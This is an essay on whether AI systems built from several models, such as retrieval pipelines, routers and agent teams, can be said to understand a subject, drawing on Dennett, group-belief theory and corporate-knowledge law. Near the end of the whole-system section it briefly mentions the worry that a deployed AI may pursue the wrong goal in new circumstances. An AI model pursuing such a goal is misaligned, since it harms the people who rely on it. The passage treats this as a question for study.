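# Attributing understanding to AI systems built from several models

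## Composite AI systems and what it means to say that one understands

A composite AI system produces its output using two or more separately identifiable models and the software that connects them. For example, a nurse might ask such a system what dose of a drug to give a patient with weak kidneys. One model searches a library of drug leaflets and selects a passage, and a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, uses the question and the passage to write an answer. If the answers were nearly always right, many people would say that the system understands dosage, but it is not obvious what would make them correct. The search model cannot explain anything, and the language model may get the dose wrong without the passage. The remaining candidate for what understands dosage is the whole system, which consists of the two models and the code that passes text between them.

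Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025), a survey of such systems, describes how it works. Software cuts the documents into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk, and the question, into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The system then selects the few chunks whose vectors are closest in direction to the question's, as measured by cosine similarity, and passes them to the language model with the question. This similarity is a rough guide to relevance, since a passage about the right drug but the wrong group of patients can score very well.

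Engineers more often use the term "compound AI system", from a 2024 Berkeley post, *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, in which Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues argued that the best results in AI increasingly come from systems with several components. Chen, Ye and Wang write such a system as *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*), where *L* is the set of language models, *C* the set of other components and *D* the design that connects them. "Compound AI system" is the broader term because it includes a single language model with a calculator attached, while a composite system needs at least two models. A component here is any model or tool inside the system that evaluators can test separately.

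### Ways of joining models

The medicine system is a pipeline in which models run in a fixed order and each one's output becomes the next one's input. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), retrieval-augmented generation and prompt chaining are the two dominant patterns in practice. In a prompt chain, the developer specifies which prompts feed which later steps and what format each step must produce.

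A router inspects each question and sends it to one of several models, usually to save money on easy questions. A cascade tries a cheap model first and moves to a more expensive one only when a checking model or a confidence score flags the cheap answer as poor. Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, reviewed 2,289 studies of such choices and excluded voting ensembles because they don't choose between models. In an ensemble, every model answers every question, and the software merges the answers, for instance by taking the majority. In a debate, several models answer, then read and criticise one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, before a vote or a separate judge model settles the result.

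In the remaining arrangement, a lead agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, assigns them to worker agents and assembles the results. An agent here is a model that software calls repeatedly so that it can use tools and act on what they return. *SkillOrchestra* (2026) describes a method for making the assignments well. The system estimates from records of earlier runs how good each agent is at each skill and how much it costs to use for that skill, then picks agents to suit the skills the current step requires.

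These designs fail in different ways, and some of the failures come from how the models are connected. Mai and colleagues found that miscalibration, where a system's confidence does not match its accuracy, was the characteristic problem in routing between models (75% of that literature). Error propagation, where one agent's mistake passes into the next agent's work, stood out in multi-agent teams (46%). They also found the evidence weakest for the multi-agent designs. Studies of these designs seldom isolate the effect of delegation, and Mai and colleagues rated 48% of the multi-agent comparisons they appraised as having a high risk of bias, compared with 38% across all the designs. Claims that a team of agents does better *because* it is a team therefore deserve some caution.

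### Why a mixture of experts usually counts as one model

Many large language models contain parts that engineers call experts, and the name suggests a composite system. The usual practice is to count such a network as one model, for reasons that lie in how it works. A transformer, the standard design for language models, is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a feed-forward block. In a mixture-of-experts network the designers replace that block with several parallel ones, the experts, and add a small router. For each token (a word or piece of a word), with vector *x*, the router computes a probability *g*ᵢ(*x*) for every expert *E*ᵢ and keeps only the few most probable, the set *T*. The output of the layer is a weighted sum:

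*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) · *E*ᵢ(*x*), over the experts *i* in *T*.

The next layer chooses afresh, so even a short sentence passes through many combinations of experts.

An expert of this sort takes in a vector and outputs a vector. Nobody can ask it a question about dosage, so it can't be tested on its own in the ordinary way. Standard training also adjusts the router and all the experts together, on all the data, and the experts do not specialize by subject. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reported that the router distributed its choices similarly for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific papers written in LaTeX, and that only a mathematics dataset produced a marginally different distribution.

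More recently, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) measured how far experts specialise by subject. In *RouterInterp*, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features people can interpret. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it, and sorted those features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert specialised in one subject, its features should fall into one cluster. Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, two openly released models, compared with about 16.6 under random assignment. So the experts have some thematic coherence, but they are far from being divided into subjects such as medicine and law. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found sharper specialisation in the late layers, but in narrow operations such as closing a LaTeX bracket.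 An expert of this kind does the same operation whatever the text is about, so it is not a candidate for understanding a subject such as dosage.

A borderline case for this convention is FlexOlmo, a language model whose developers train each expert separately on its own dataset and merge the experts afterwards (*FlexOlmo*, 2025). Their separate histories make the experts look more like distinct models, but they still exchange vectors inside shared layers. Perhaps the case does not need to be settled.

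### Understanding, knowledge, belief and intention

Understanding here means a graded grasp of how the elements of a subject depend on one another, shown in explaining, predicting and handling new cases. In *Machine understanding*, a review that draws on philosophy, cognitive science and computer science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and ask anyone who makes a claim about it to specify both. For the medicine system, the target might be the dosing of a single drug, dosing rules in general, or the pharmacology behind the rules. They distinguish between a general type of model, a particular trained model, an "embedded" system, which is a trained model with access to outside resources, and a "distributed" system, which is a whole ensemble whose understanding need not reside in any one member. Claiming that the language model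 understands dosage when it has a search tool is therefore different from claiming that the model and tool together understand it, even though the same software is running. Which software counts as part of the system is a separate question.

Knowledge is easier to acquire than understanding. A nurse can know from a leaflet that a drug's dose should be halved below a certain level of kidney function without knowing why, and she will be stuck when she meets a patient the leaflet doesn't cover. Some philosophers treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, either of explanations or of dependence relations. Since philosophers standardly take knowledge to involve true belief, machine understanding would then depend on whether machines have beliefs, which is disputed. Chen, Grimm and colleagues suggest that the relevant content could instead be in internal representations that are not beliefs, which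 would avoid the dispute.

To believe something is to take it to be true, and whether language models do so is far from settled. Millière and Buckner (2026) set out the positions in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state counts as belief-like only if it tracks the truth, is coherent with other such states, can be read out by the same method across different topics, and guides the model's output. Current detection methods do not meet this standard. When researchers trained classifiers to pick out truth from a model's internal activity, the classifiers did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they had been trained on. Cappelen and Dever argue from how people describe chatbots. People reliably and literally say that chatbots answer questions, answering is a mental act, and anyone who accepts that chatbots perform it must also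 accept that they have the beliefs and intentions that make sense of it. This argument gives an odd result for the medicine system, because the nurse would say "it answered me" of the pair, and it is unclear which component, if either, would hold the belief.

Intention concerns what a system is set on doing, which can vary independently of how well it understands a subject. Millière and Buckner report Butlin's suggestion that a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps. Having desires requires more, including an integrated set of goals that the system has acquired through learning, whereas most agents built on language models get their goals from designers. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions "intentional states", using "intentional" in the technical sense of being about something. One ground for attributing such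 states to a system is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

### What understanding might consist in

Chen, Grimm and colleagues compare the main accounts of understanding using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of real observations. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and ignores air resistance. On some test, LOOK-UP scores 83% and EQUATION scores 76%. Two scientists can agree on both scores and still disagree about which program understands falling objects more deeply.

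On one family of accounts, understanding depends on what is inside the system, above all on whether it represents how things depend on one another. EQUATION represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP does not, so on these accounts EQUATION has the better claim to understanding, despite its lower score. But a system may have such a representation and not use it. Few people would say a student understood Newton's law of gravitation if she kept misapplying it, even if a brain scan showed the law encoded in her head. It is also hard to establish what a system has inside. One system predicted taxi routes well, but its predictions implied a street map with impossible streets.

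On ability accounts, understanding consists in the performance itself: making predictions, solving problems, and answering questions about what would happen if things had been different. These accounts need not favour LOOK-UP, because it fails when asked for a time that is missing from its table, while EQUATION succeeds. They do need a rule for inferring a general ability from a finite set of test results. This is difficult with language models, which sometimes pass a benchmark and then fail on trivial variations of the same items. Millière and Buckner therefore treat performance as evidence of competence, but evidence that later findings can overturn.

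The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld identifies understanding with compression. Roughly, someone understands a subject to the extent that a compact representation lets her regenerate a lot of useful information about it. For example, one line of algebra can replace an endless table of times and distances for falling objects. The account is a hybrid because it requires both a representation and the ability to use it.

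The library of leaflets in the medicine system is a large look-up table. Whether the library and the language model together amount to anything more depends on what the model contributes when a patient's case falls between two rows of a leaflet. An investigator would look for that contribution in different places depending on which of the three accounts they followed.

None of them requires settling whether the system is conscious. Some philosophers think certain kinds of understanding need experience, such as the conscious act of imagining, and Chen, Grimm and colleagues list experience as an optional requirement that can be added to any account. Another is a suitable causal history linking the system to the thing it supposedly understands. Requiring experience is most plausible for understanding another person's grief and much less plausible for understanding dosage. Keeping the questions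 of understanding and consciousness separate is also useful in practice, because the public is readier than specialists to attribute consciousness to these systems. In a survey that Millière and Buckner cite, 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, while most philosophers and cognitive scientists who work on the question think current language models are unlikely to have any.

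### Three views about systems with several models

These accounts concern what understanding is. A composite system also raises the question of where to look for understanding, on which there are three main views.

- On the whole-system view, people are justified in attributing understanding to a system when treating the whole as an agent that understands predicts its behaviour well.
- On the component-score view, they should work the attribution out from the scores of the parts by a stated rule.
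- On the organisation view, the attribution depends on whether the parts produce the output through a process that tracks the subject matter.

The whole-system view fits best with ability accounts of understanding, and the organisation view with accounts based on a system's internal workings. The component-score view is a proposal about how to calculate an attribution, so its defenders could hold almost any theory of what they are calculating.

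Combining scores for different *parts* of a system is also easy to confuse with combining scores for different *abilities*, which examiners often do. A test battery in pharmacology might give separate marks for recalling dose limits, adjusting them for kidney function and explaining the adjustment, and then report a weighted total. All the marks belong to one candidate. An evaluator could give that battery to the medicine pair as a unit, scoring only its final answers, and never learn that it contains two models. Combining scores for parts means testing the search model on whether it finds the right passage, testing the language model on whether it answers correctly from a passage supplied to it, and inferring something about the pair. SkillOrchestra's records have both dimensions, with a row for each agent and a column for each skill. Adding along a row gives a profile of one agent, while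 adding down a column gives a total for a group, and whether that total describes anything depends on how the group works together. In the notation of Chen, Ye and Wang, component scores give information about *L* and *C* but not about *D*.

Whether people think a system understands affects what they trust it to do. Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine an AI psychiatrist with the power to prescribe medication for anxiety. People could agree about all its test results and still disagree about whether to allow it, because they differ on what the results show. Familiar exams are a poor guide here. The same researchers note that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. A law student's high score is good evidence of wider legal competence because of other facts about law students, which may not hold for a machine. Interpreting a composite system's score on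 a licensing exam also requires checking the assumption that a single mind took the exam. A hospital that believes the medicine pair understands dosage may let it advise on patients whose circumstances aren't covered by any leaflet. If the hospital regards the pair as a good search tool attached to a fluent text generator, it will want to see the passage behind every answer and will send unusual patients to a pharmacist.

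## Judging the whole system by how well the attribution predicts it

The whole-system view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. He wrote about people, animals and chess computers, and more about belief than understanding. His argument still applies to composite AI systems because it doesn't depend on how many parts a system has.

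### The physical, design and intentional stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. One way, which he called the physical stance, is to start from the machine's physical state and use the laws of nature to trace the electrical signals through to a move. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables, so people mostly keep it for breakdowns, such as predicting that a machine will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

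A predictor taking the design stance knows what each part is for and assumes it will work as intended. Someone who has the chess program can work out its reply to any move by following its instructions. The parts can be as small as transistors or as large as the routines that generate and test strategies.

Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict in this way. An opponent did better to take the intentional stance, asking what the most rational move would be, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the information the machine had. The design stance assumes that the program is in working order. The intentional stance also assumes that the design is good, so its predictions fail wherever the program has a weakness. Dennett regarded the choice of stance as practical. The same person can take the intentional stance as the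 computer's opponent, the design stance as its programmer and the physical stance as its repairer.

All three stances work for the medicine system. A technician uses the physical stance to predict that the system will stop answering if the server room overheats. An engineer who knows how the search model ranks passages uses the design stance to predict that it will sometimes pick a passage about the wrong group of patients. The nurse uses the intentional stance to predict a suitable dose, because she thinks the system knows the dosing rules and is trying to give safe advice.

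### The intentional strategy on a dosing question

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described the strategy as a procedure. The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Suppose a drug's leaflet gives the usual dose as 200 mg twice a day, halved if the patient's kidneys filter less than 30 ml of blood plasma a minute. The nurse asks about a patient whose rate is 25. Dennett's rule is to credit the system with believing all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Those include the leaflet's dosing instructions and the rate the nurse typed in, but not the patient's allergy, which nobody mentioned. The system's purpose suggests a desire to recommend a safe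 and effective dose. A rational agent with these beliefs and this desire would recommend 100 mg twice a day, so the attribution predicts that the system will too.

Anyone who had read the leaflet could have guessed that. The attribution becomes more useful when the predictor varies the case. If the nurse corrects the rate to 60, the system should go back to 200 mg. An agent that wanted to give a safe dose would ask for the rate if she left it out, and would point out if two leaflets disagreed.

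The contents of the stored leaflets count as something the system believes only if they shape its answers. Dennett gives the example of a man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English. He possesses the information, but in too weak a sense to explain anything he does. A system that merely stores the leaflets is in the same position.

Suppose instead that the system recommends 200 mg for the patient whose rate is 25. When a prediction fails, people revise their view of what the agent knows or how it ranks its goals before they question its rationality. The nurse might conclude that the system never saw the warning, or that it ranks answering promptly above answering safely. A false belief must have arisen mainly from true ones. For instance, the system may have correctly read a leaflet that was out of date. As the exceptions accumulate, Dennett says, intentional predictions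 become so cumbersome that the predictor drops the assumption of rationality and falls back on the design stance.

### Why Dennett thinks belief is objective

Dennett tied belief to a strategy for making predictions, the intentional stance, but he denied that this makes belief exist only in the mind of the person predicting. People are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works when they do is a matter of fact. He accepted that this made him both a realist about belief and an interpretationist, someone who holds that having a belief depends on how the system is best interpreted.

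In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines Martians who can use physics alone to predict everything humans do. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. He or countless other people could have placed the same order with countless different movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who didn't see this would have missed a real pattern.

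Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made the idea of a pattern more exact. Take a picture made of 900 dots, each of them black or white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots are random, no shorter description will reproduce the picture. If each row repeats ten black dots and ten white dots, with a few dots out of place, then the rule and a list of the exceptions will together be much shorter than the full list. A pattern is real when some description of this kind exists:

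length of rule + length of exceptions < length of full list.

The pattern is there whether or not anyone has noticed it, and it can be real although it is noisy.

His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. A big enough arrangement can work as a general-purpose computer, and so can play chess. An observer could predict White's next move by calculating the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out the best move in her head. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly, but it takes far less work. Attributing beliefs and desires is compression of this sort. Here the observer has the compact representation, whereas on Wilkenfeld's account of understanding it belongs to the one who understands.

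In 1971 Dennett claimed only that attributing beliefs to the chess computer worked, and he set aside whether it *really* had them. By 1981 he held that having beliefs is simply being reliably predictable in this way. The whole-system view depends on the later claim, which Dennett qualified by saying that some systems' beliefs are richer than others'. A thermostat seems to believe that the room is too cold, but the same device could control the water level in a tank, so hardly anything makes its internal state a belief about *heat*. The more ways a device has of sensing and affecting its surroundings, the fewer other jobs it could do unchanged, and the more definite its beliefs become.

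The medicine system is closer to the thermostat than its fluent answers suggest, because it is easy to repurpose. If someone replaced the leaflets with tractor manuals, the same two models would advise farmers on spare parts. A system that also read laboratory results and tracked how patients did after treatment would be much harder to repurpose, and we would have more reason to attribute beliefs about dosage to it.

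### The case for applying the view to composites

To use the strategy, a predictor must know a system's purpose and what information reaches it, but she doesn't need to know what is inside. Dennett wrote that people treat chess computers as intentional systems regardless of what the computers are made of or where they came from. A predictor can likewise disregard the number of models inside a system.

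The view is appealing for composites because the attribution gives people information that a list of components doesn't. The medicine system consists of an embedding model, a store of vectors and a language model. Nobody could tell from that list what the system will recommend for a patient with a filtration rate of 25, or whether it will ask for a missing value. Someone who is told that it "understands dosing in kidney disease" can form expectations about how it will handle thousands of questions.

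The attribution can also still hold after a part is replaced. Suppose the hospital changes to a language model from another company. Much of what its engineers knew about the old model's behaviour is now useless, but if the answers are as good as before, the nurse's expectations still hold. Dennett makes the same point with spark plugs. Different devices fit the same socket without affecting how the engine runs, and someone who doesn't realise this hasn't understood engines. The attribution needs to be checked after each replacement, because the new model might stop prompting for missing values, and then the nurse would have to revise what she believes about the system.

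### A fleet of underwater vehicles

Horn, Hallin and colleagues (2013), in *Intentional State-Ascription in Multi-Agent Systems*, applied Dennett's approach to the University of Idaho's unmanned underwater vehicles, a group of robots that cooperate on tasks such as searching a minefield. The vehicles use a language designed for them to exchange 13-bit messages that give the sender's identity, role in the fleet and current task. A vehicle can also ask permission to broadcast a longer message, such as the location of an object that looks like a mine. If a message doesn't arrive, a vehicle can substitute the one it expected.

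Horn and colleagues argue that each vehicle is an intentional system, and that the vehicles take the intentional stance towards one another, because each has to distinguish the facts from what the sender of a message believes. They regard the fleet as an intentional system too, since it does things, such as mapping an area, that require the vehicles to share information. Some people would object that a part of an intentional system can't be one itself, just as a person's hand has no beliefs. Horn and colleagues reply that the immune system acts on information and pursues a goal inside a person who may know nothing about it, and that football teams consist of people with beliefs of their own. They add that belief comes in degrees and that the vehicles have it in a much poorer form than humans do.

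These replies make it plausible that one can attribute intentional states to a whole and its parts without contradiction. The chapter is weaker evidence that the stance predicts fleets well, because its argument rests on how the vehicles work and it contains no scored predictions. The claim about the vehicles' attitudes to one another is also stronger than it needs to be, because a program that stores each report with the sender's name and marks it as unconfirmed can separate reports from facts without attributing a belief to anyone.

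### From predicting beliefs to attributing understanding

Dennett's strategy lets us attribute beliefs and desires, but a defender of the whole-system view needs a further step to attribute understanding. Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, supplies that step for human groups by arguing that to understand something is to have enough of the abilities appropriate to it. He rejects the view that understanding is a private mental state which these abilities merely reveal. Nobody can inspect such a state in another person, and people decide which states are the right ones by looking at what they enable someone to do. If a brilliant geometer's mental states turned out to be quite unexpected, we would widen our idea of the right mental state rather than deny that she understood geometry.

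The account requires a wide range of abilities because a student who has memorised one correct answer will fail when asked to rephrase it or apply it to a practical problem. Systems that succeed without any grasp of the subject remain a problem for every view that judges understanding by performance.

Abilities must also belong to something, and Delarivière assigns them to an "epistemic agent", which he defines as anything whose behaviour the epistemic stance successfully explains or predicts. The epistemic stance is Dennett's intentional stance with a narrower focus on beliefs, aims such as solving a problem, and tactics such as breaking the problem into parts. Someone takes this stance towards the medicine system when she says that it asked for the filtration rate *in order to* find out whether the kidney rule applied.

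Delarivière adds a condition that Dennett does not. Treating a group as an agent must rely on a pattern at the group level, and the understanding belongs to the group rather than its members only if that pattern has no straightforward mapping onto patterns among the members. If one pharmacist in a committee of ten answers every question about drugs, the understanding is hers. By the same reasoning, if a composite system's skill at dosage came entirely from one component, the composite would not be the right subject, however well the attribution predicted its answers. *Do Scientific Communities Understand?* takes a more cautious position, offering a fictionalist account intended to make sense of scientific communities' understanding without treating the community as a subject in its own right.

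### Interpreting systems that talk

Interpretationism about language models is tempting because people already speak of them as knowing things and trying to help. Cappelen and Dever take such talk to be literally true and infer beliefs and intentions from it. Dennett accepted such descriptions more readily but concluded less from them. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Dennett accepted that the intentional stance works a little for lightning. For him, people differ from lightning in that the stance lets us predict much more about them. On his approach, "it answered me" gives the nurse a reason to start testing predictions about the medicine system, and those predictions must succeed to support attributing understanding to it.

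According to Dennett, the concept of belief applies to a talking system only if its beliefs are mostly true and it mostly believes what it claims to believe. Listeners who doubt a speaker's sincerity look at how the speaker behaves, but a chatbot that only produces text shows little behavior beyond what it says. Composite systems often show more. For example, if a system connected to a hospital's records writes that kidney function matters for a drug, an observer can check whether it looks up the patient's latest blood test before recommending a dose.

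Language can also make beliefs look more definite than they are. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for some baked beans and is asked how many. She can give a number, but she had no desire for that exact number before she was asked. Similarly, if a form requires the medicine system to enter one dose in milligrams, the system will give a precise figure even when its answers vary widely with slight changes in the question's wording. An interpreter who wants to know what the system believes should look at the whole spread of answers.

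### The lectern objection

If predictive success is enough for belief, too many things may count as having beliefs. Dennett himself raised this problem in a lecture, where he noted that one could treat his lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. That attribution correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put.

He replies that the attribution gives us no predictive power we lacked before. We already knew the lectern wouldn't move, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to make the prediction.

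This rules out the lectern, but it makes the test stricter than the definition of a real pattern suggests. "It wants to stay where it is" is much shorter than an hourly list of the lectern's positions, so it would pass a test based only on compression. It fails because "it stays where it is" is shorter still and predicts the same thing. An attribution therefore has to improve on the best simple rival description, and some composites will fail for the same reason as the lectern. For example, a system's router might send every dosing question to a model that always tells the nurse to consult a pharmacist. Saying that the system believes dosing is dangerous and wants to protect patients would predict every reply correctly, but so would the simpler description "it always gives the same reply."

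### When engineers know the wiring

Engineers who build a composite have a better rival description of it because they know how it works. Suppose the software that cuts the leaflets into chunks separates a drug's usual dose from the warning about kidneys. An engineer who notices this can predict that the system will recommend the full dose to patients who should have half. The nurse, who reasons from the knowledge and goals attributed to the system, wrongly predicts that it will recommend the half dose.

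Dennett conceded in *Real Patterns* that design-stance predictions trump intentional-stance ones, and that physical-stance predictions trump both. He had earlier urged theorists, in *Intentional Systems*, to move to the design stance whenever they can, because a theory that explains behaviour by citing an intelligent agent leaves the intelligence unexplained. If engineers can predict a composite system's behaviour from its design, the claim that it understands seems to add nothing.

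Horn and colleagues answer that, for their fleet, the design stance "collapses" into the intentional stance, because the designers thought of the vehicles as agents with beliefs and goals. This is unconvincing because the way engineers thought while writing a program doesn't restrict how other people can predict its behavior. Someone with the code could trace the effects of a 13-bit message without mentioning belief.

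Dennett's own defence is that the better predictions usually take too much time and effort. He imagines two people betting on the same noisy series of dots. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts a lot of errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. Jones may still get just as rich, since he can place more bets in the time Brown spends calculating. Dennett concludes that both patterns are real. If he is right, the pattern the nurse relies on is still real despite the engineer's success, although that success shows that hers is the noisier one.

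An engineer who knows the wiring of a composite built from language models knows which text reaches the language model, but not what the model will write. To predict that, she will usually assume that the model takes in the passage and tries to follow its instructions. She is then combining a design-stance description of the system with an intentional-stance description of one component, and this combination is a more serious rival to the whole-system view than the pure design stance is. For the medicine system, the whole-system view can hardly improve on it, because she can state it in a few sentences and use it to predict both the nurse's successes and the error caused by the divided leaflet. "The pair understands dosage" adds little for someone who knows the wiring, though it is useful shorthand for someone who doesn't.

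The comparison may come out differently for a system of a hundred agents that delegate tasks and revise a shared plan. The engineer would have to follow thousands of messages, and a small mistake about one agent could spoil her predictions about the others. A description of the whole system as pursuing a goal would still be short, but its accuracy would have to be tested by having people predict the same new cases from this description and from the engineer's, in the same amount of time. Dennett's arguments show that the whole-system description could predict better, but not that it does for any particular system.

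A good record of predictions also doesn't explain why the predictions succeed. A commenter on *Grokking the intentional stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this problem when discussing the risks of advanced AI. People fear that an AI system will behave in new and harmful ways after its release because it is pursuing the wrong goal. If having a goal only means being predictable from the intentional stance, we still need to explain why the stance will keep working in the new circumstances. For animals, Dennett's answer is natural selection, which favours creatures that respond appropriately to common events in their environment. For the medicine system, the answer would have to come from how its makers trained and connected the models. Successful intentional predictions can't provide it because, as Dennett pointed out, they neither confirm nor refute any particular account of a system's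 design. A hospital that wants to use the system for patients whom no leaflet covers would therefore also have to examine how it works internally.

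## Judging the system by combining the scores of its parts

Suppose the medicine system's search model picks the right passage for 90% of dosing questions, and its language model gives the right dose 90% of the time when given the right passage. The component-score view needs a rule for combining those two scores into one verdict on the pair.

### Who holds the view

Engineers ordinarily test parts separately, and the engineering case for component scores is strong. SkillOrchestra's records of agents' skills are one example of the practice. But predicting that a team will do well at a task is a weaker claim than saying it understands the subject, and nobody seems to have defended the component-score view as a theory of understanding. The nearest things to a defence come from debates about what groups believe and what companies know.

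Suppose the medicine system gives the wrong dose for about a fifth of its questions. An end-to-end test, which scores only the final answers, reveals the errors but not which model causes them. If component tests show that the search model finds the right passage for only 82% of questions, while the language model reads 99% of passages correctly, a better language model will hardly help.

Evaluators can also reuse the scores. A hospital choosing among five search models and six language models could assemble thirty systems. It could test each of the eleven models once and, with a reliable rule for combining the scores, estimate the results of all thirty systems before building any of them.

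Component tests can also expose a weak part that a good overall score hides. Suppose the language model has learned the doses of common drugs in training and makes little use of the passages it receives. The pair will do well on a test about common drugs even if the search model keeps returning the wrong leaflet, but it will fail on a new drug. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite case in *A Definition of AGI*, where a search tool makes up for a language model's unreliable recall. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of general ability. Since understanding involves handling new cases, a hospital that finds a weak part has reason to doubt the system's understanding before a patient's case exposes the problem.

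### Summative accounts of group belief

On a summative account, saying that a group believes something is shorthand for saying that its members do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* attributes this view to Anthony Quinton's "Social Objects" (1975). In the simplest version the entry gives, a group believes that *p* if and only if all or most of its members believe that *p*. This rule combines scores by counting each member as a yes or no and requiring a majority of yeses.

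The philosopher Margaret Gilbert is the best-known critic of such accounts. She asks us to imagine a philosophy department whose members all privately think that eating meat is immoral but keep quiet for fear of how colleagues and students would react. We would hardly say that the *department* believes it. One could also require that the members all know that most of them share the belief. Gilbert replies with two company committees that have the same members, one drawing up a dress code and the other assessing the new phones. Every member thinks spandex is unsuitable for the office, and they all know this about one another. The dress code committee may well believe that spandex is unsuitable, but the phone committee has no view on spandex.

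The two committees have the same members with the same beliefs, so no rule based only on members' beliefs can distinguish them. The same problem arises for composite systems. In a second medicine system, the language model might write its answer first and the search model then find a leaflet to cite in support. This system would have the same parts as the original, with the same scores, but the leaflets would not influence the doses it gives.

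*Modelling collective belief* (Gilbert, 1987) proposed instead that a group believes what its members jointly accept. Most theorists agree with Gilbert that summative accounts are inadequate, although Angelo Corlett has defended the simple version. Some alternatives still depend largely on members' own beliefs. *Group Belief* (Shokri, 2025), for example, requires that a sufficient majority believe the proposition in light of considerations about the group, and believe that most of the others do too.

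*Group Understanding* considers a similar account, on which a group understands something if and only if most or all of its members do, and argues that it faces serious problems. The medicine system fails this test because the search model can't explain anything, so at most one of the two members understands dosage. Counting members makes more sense for a panel of language models that all answer the same question. The parts of a pipeline do different jobs, so a rule for pipelines has to combine different kinds of contributions.

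### What the Bank of New England knew

American law has a rule of this kind for companies, called the collective knowledge doctrine. Its best-known source is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a federal appeals court decision about unreported cash withdrawals. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report any cash transaction above that amount, but this bank reported none of his until May 1985, after receiving a grand jury subpoena.

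The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would let the jury convict it merely for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and that it doesn't matter whether employees who handle one part of an operation know what those handling another part are doing.

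*The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* explains why courts might want such a rule. Without it, managers could protect a company by dividing up the work so that no employee ever knew enough to be guilty. That is a good reason to hold a company responsible as if it knew, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the company will do. When the medicine system retrieves a drug's usual dose without the kidney warning, the patient gets twice the right dose. Under the court's rule, the system still knows everything it needs, because the library contains the warning and the language model can halve a number. The court rejected the bank's complaint about communications, but a hospital should make the same complaint about this system, because the warning never reached the language model.

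Even in the bank's case, the judge didn't add up intentions. The jury could find that the bank had acted wilfully only if a single employee had wilfully failed to file a report or the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. For the second finding, the judge directed the jury to the bank's policies and its efforts to inform its staff and check their work. The case is also a poor test of adding up knowledge, because there was evidence that the head tellers knew about both the withdrawals and the duty to report them.

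The doctrine appears only sporadically in case law, according to *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), an article by the law firm Covington. Diamantis's *Functional Corporate Knowledge* criticises the law for applying the same doctrine to all corporations, although what knowledge involves varies with a corporation's size and industry. A single rule for combining scores in all composite systems would be open to a similar criticism, because the right rule depends on how the parts are connected.

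### Five combining rules

For a system with *n* parts, let *p*ᵢ be the proportion of cases in which part *i* does its job correctly. Errors are independent if a part is no more or less likely to fail on a case when another part has failed on it. Each of the five common rules gives the whole system's score only under certain conditions.

| Rule | Formula | When it gives the score of the whole | Two parts at 0.90 |
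|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n* | One part handles each case, and all parts get equal shares | 0.90 |
| Weighted mean | *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, with weights adding up to 1 | One part handles each case, and part *i* gets a share *w*ᵢ | 0.90 |
| Minimum | smallest *p*ᵢ | Every part must succeed, and errors overlap as much as possible | 0.90 |
| Product | *p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ | Every part must succeed, and errors are independent | 0.81 |
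| One minus the product of failure rates | 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ) | One success is enough, and errors are independent | 0.99 |

The mean and the weighted mean suit a router. They need no assumption about independence, because only one part acts on each question, but they assume that each model is as accurate on the questions it receives as it was on its test. For a pipeline, the mean can be misleading. If the search model always found the right passage and the language model always misread it, the mean would be 0.50 and every answer would be wrong. The minimum is a safe upper limit for a pipeline, because when every part must succeed, the system cannot succeed more often than its weakest part.

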